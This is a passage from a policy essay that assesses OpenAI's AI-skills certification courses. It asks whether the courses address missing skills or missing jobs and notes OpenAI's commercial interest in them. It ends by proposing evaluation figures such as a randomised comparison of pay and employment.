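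OpenAI also planned to connect its certifications with training and education near its data centres, starting in 2026 in Abilene, Texas. If people who finish the training can get jobs there, this would be the part of OpenAI's plans most like a sectoral programme. A funder could reasonably ask for the results from Abilene before paying for a similar scheme elsewhere.

A one-hour course can be worthwhile without raising anyone's pay by 30%, and it would be unfair to expect that much. If an employee earns $60,000 a year, or about $30 an hour, the course costs the employer $30 of working time. The employer recovers that within a year if the employee becomes 0.05% more productive. Across 10 million such employees, that improvement would be worth $300 million a year. This would make the course a sensible use of an hour, but it wouldn't prepare somebody whose job is about to disappear.

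### Missing skills or missing jobs

Training helps most when employers can't fill vacancies because applicants lack a skill. When there are too few vacancies, training mainly changes who gets them. For example, if 100 people apply for ten office jobs, employers will still hire ten people even if 50 of the applicants have an AI credential.

OpenAI's *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025) cites PwC figures showing that job adverts asking for AI skills rose by 7.5% in a year, while the total number of adverts fell by 11.3%. OpenAI presents this as evidence of demand for AI skills, which it is, but it also means that job seekers as a whole had fewer vacancies to apply for.

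The evidence on young workers points more clearly to a shortage of jobs. OpenAI cites a Stanford study which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% in relative terms between late 2022 and July 2025. People in their early twenties seem unlikely to be worse at using chatbots than their older colleagues. A more natural explanation is that employers need fewer juniors when AI can do some of their work, though other causes are possible.

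In the foreword to *AI at Work*, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, warns that AI could "push the first rung of the career ladder out of reach" for many graduates faster than new jobs appear. Chatterji thinks the response begins with more AI education and training. That might help graduates compete for the remaining junior jobs, but employers would have to create new ones.

The evidence on unemployment is less clear. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by what AI may do to them:

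- About 18% of jobs, such as data entry and telemarketing, face a relatively high risk of automation.
- About 24%, such as law, accounting and teaching, will probably be reorganised but still need people.
- About 12%, such as tutoring, could grow because AI makes the service cheaper.
- The other 46%, such as plumbing and roofing, will change less in the near future.

Since early 2024, unemployment has risen more in some of the less exposed occupations than in those at greatest risk. OpenAI cautions that AI could still be having an effect, because changes may appear in hiring, pay or entry-level jobs before anyone is laid off. It also found that ChatGPT use is about three times as common in the most at-risk occupations as in the workforce generally, so many of these workers have already tried it, although they may not use it well.

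OpenAI recommends updated training for the jobs that will be reorganised, about 35 million of them. For the 27 million or so at high risk, it recommends early-warning systems, targeted help and local plans for moving people into other work. Judging by these recommendations, AI Foundations suits people whose jobs will be reorganised much better than those whose jobs are at high risk.

The furniture company example shows why even successful training might not protect jobs. Suppose one of its clerks cuts the time for Friday's late-order emails from two hours to 75 minutes. That helps the clerk, but if ten clerks saved the same share of time on everything they did, six or seven could do all the work. The company would keep all ten only if orders grew or it found other useful work for them. Nayak told Congress that AI and the right training could speed up as much as 56% of the tasks people do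 at work, and concluded that AI is not a replacement for human work. That conclusion doesn't follow from the 56% figure, which doesn't measure how much more work customers will want.

A lack of jobs seems to be the bigger obstacle for people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI, while a lack of skills may matter more for people whose current jobs are changing. This judgement is tentative. A task force convened by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, warned in its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) that the data needed to track AI's effects on work in real time does not yet exist at the necessary scale or quality.

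Large employers could fill some of that gap, but they have little reason to do so voluntarily. In June 2026, around the time Walmart opened its OpenAI certificate to staff, its shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on how AI affects its workplace, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Shareholders Reject Bid to Require AI Workplace Impact Report* (2026).

### Who benefits from the training

OpenAI is fairly open about its commercial interest. When it released the Academy version of AI Foundations, it wrote that "we view learning as part of deployment" and invited organisations to contact its sales team. In *AI at Work*, it describes the certifications as covering several levels of "use of ChatGPT". Companies are more likely to renew their ChatGPT accounts if their staff know how to use them.

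The sharpest critics of this kind of training, such as Matt Miller and Benjamin Riley, were discussing the teachers' union academy. They object that the companies are promoting their products, and this applies more strongly to AI Foundations because OpenAI writes and controls that course itself.

Some of OpenAI's policy proposals would also bring it customers. *AI at Work* suggests letting small businesses use money from two federal research programmes, which distribute more than $4 billion a year, to adopt AI. It also proposes starter kits for small firms that could include a library of ChatGPT prompts. Other AI companies would benefit too, but OpenAI is still asking for public money to increase demand for what it sells.

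A separate objection is that the courses could shift the burden of disruption onto workers. OpenAI sells tools that change people's jobs and, through its courses, asks those people to adapt, sometimes in their own time. If they lose their jobs anyway, it becomes easy to blame them for not learning enough. A government that pays for AI courses instead of unemployment support would leave workers with more of the risk.

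OpenAI replies that workers would be worse off without the training. Nayak argued that the benefits of AI may otherwise go to people who already have the time, skills and resources to use it well. OpenAI points out that most people use ChatGPT for free, and the Academy's courses are also free. OpenAI also says in *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* that employers should pay for training time and that AI companies should make it easy for customers to switch to a competitor.

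OpenAI does not present training as the whole answer either. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports more money for training and AI literacy, and regional hubs that bring together employers, unions and colleges. It also says it is committed to developing a more ambitious plan that considers portable benefits, tax changes, public wealth funds and safety nets that adapt to conditions. Workers keep portable benefits when they change jobs, and a public wealth fund could give citizens a share of the gains from AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already suggested such a fund and a faster safety net in April.

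If they become law, these ideas would answer much of the objection that workers bear the cost. OpenAI can run a course itself, but only governments can change taxes and benefits, so its lobbying matters more than its papers. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* gives a reason for doubt. OpenAI had lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included outside audits, incident reporting and a public computing cluster. Its April paper then proposed similar measures. The article allows that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state making these rules.

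OpenAI can profit from a course that also helps people, and free access is valuable even to someone who later becomes a paying customer. A more practical concern for funders is that public money for AI literacy could pay for training in one company's product. Funders could avoid this by requiring learners to practise with at least two companies' tools and by paying for results instead of enrolments.

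### Figures OpenAI could publish

OpenAI wrote in *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* that it couldn't predict "X jobs by Y date". That was reasonable, but it means OpenAI has set a target for credentials and none for what happens to the people who earn them.

OpenAI could still measure jobs and pay afterwards, as long as it had a fair comparison group. It could create one at its partner organisations by choosing at random which interested staff take the course first and which wait a year.

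The experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a $1,000 difference in annual pay, if pay has a standard deviation of $35,000. Researchers could use fewer people if they knew what everyone earned before the experiment. The two groups together would include only about as many people as OpenAI has to certify every week to reach its target.

Other useful figures should be easier to produce, since the OpenAI Certified app already records completions and assessment results. These figures would allow a fair judgement:

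- How many different people in the United States have earned each award, and which awards count towards the 10 million.
- How many people started each course, finished it, and passed the assessment on the first attempt.
- What jobs they had at the start, including how many were unemployed or in occupations at high risk of automation.
- How well they did on a realistic work task compared with similar people who hadn't taken the course.
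- How many were in work a year later, and what they earned, compared with the group that had to wait.
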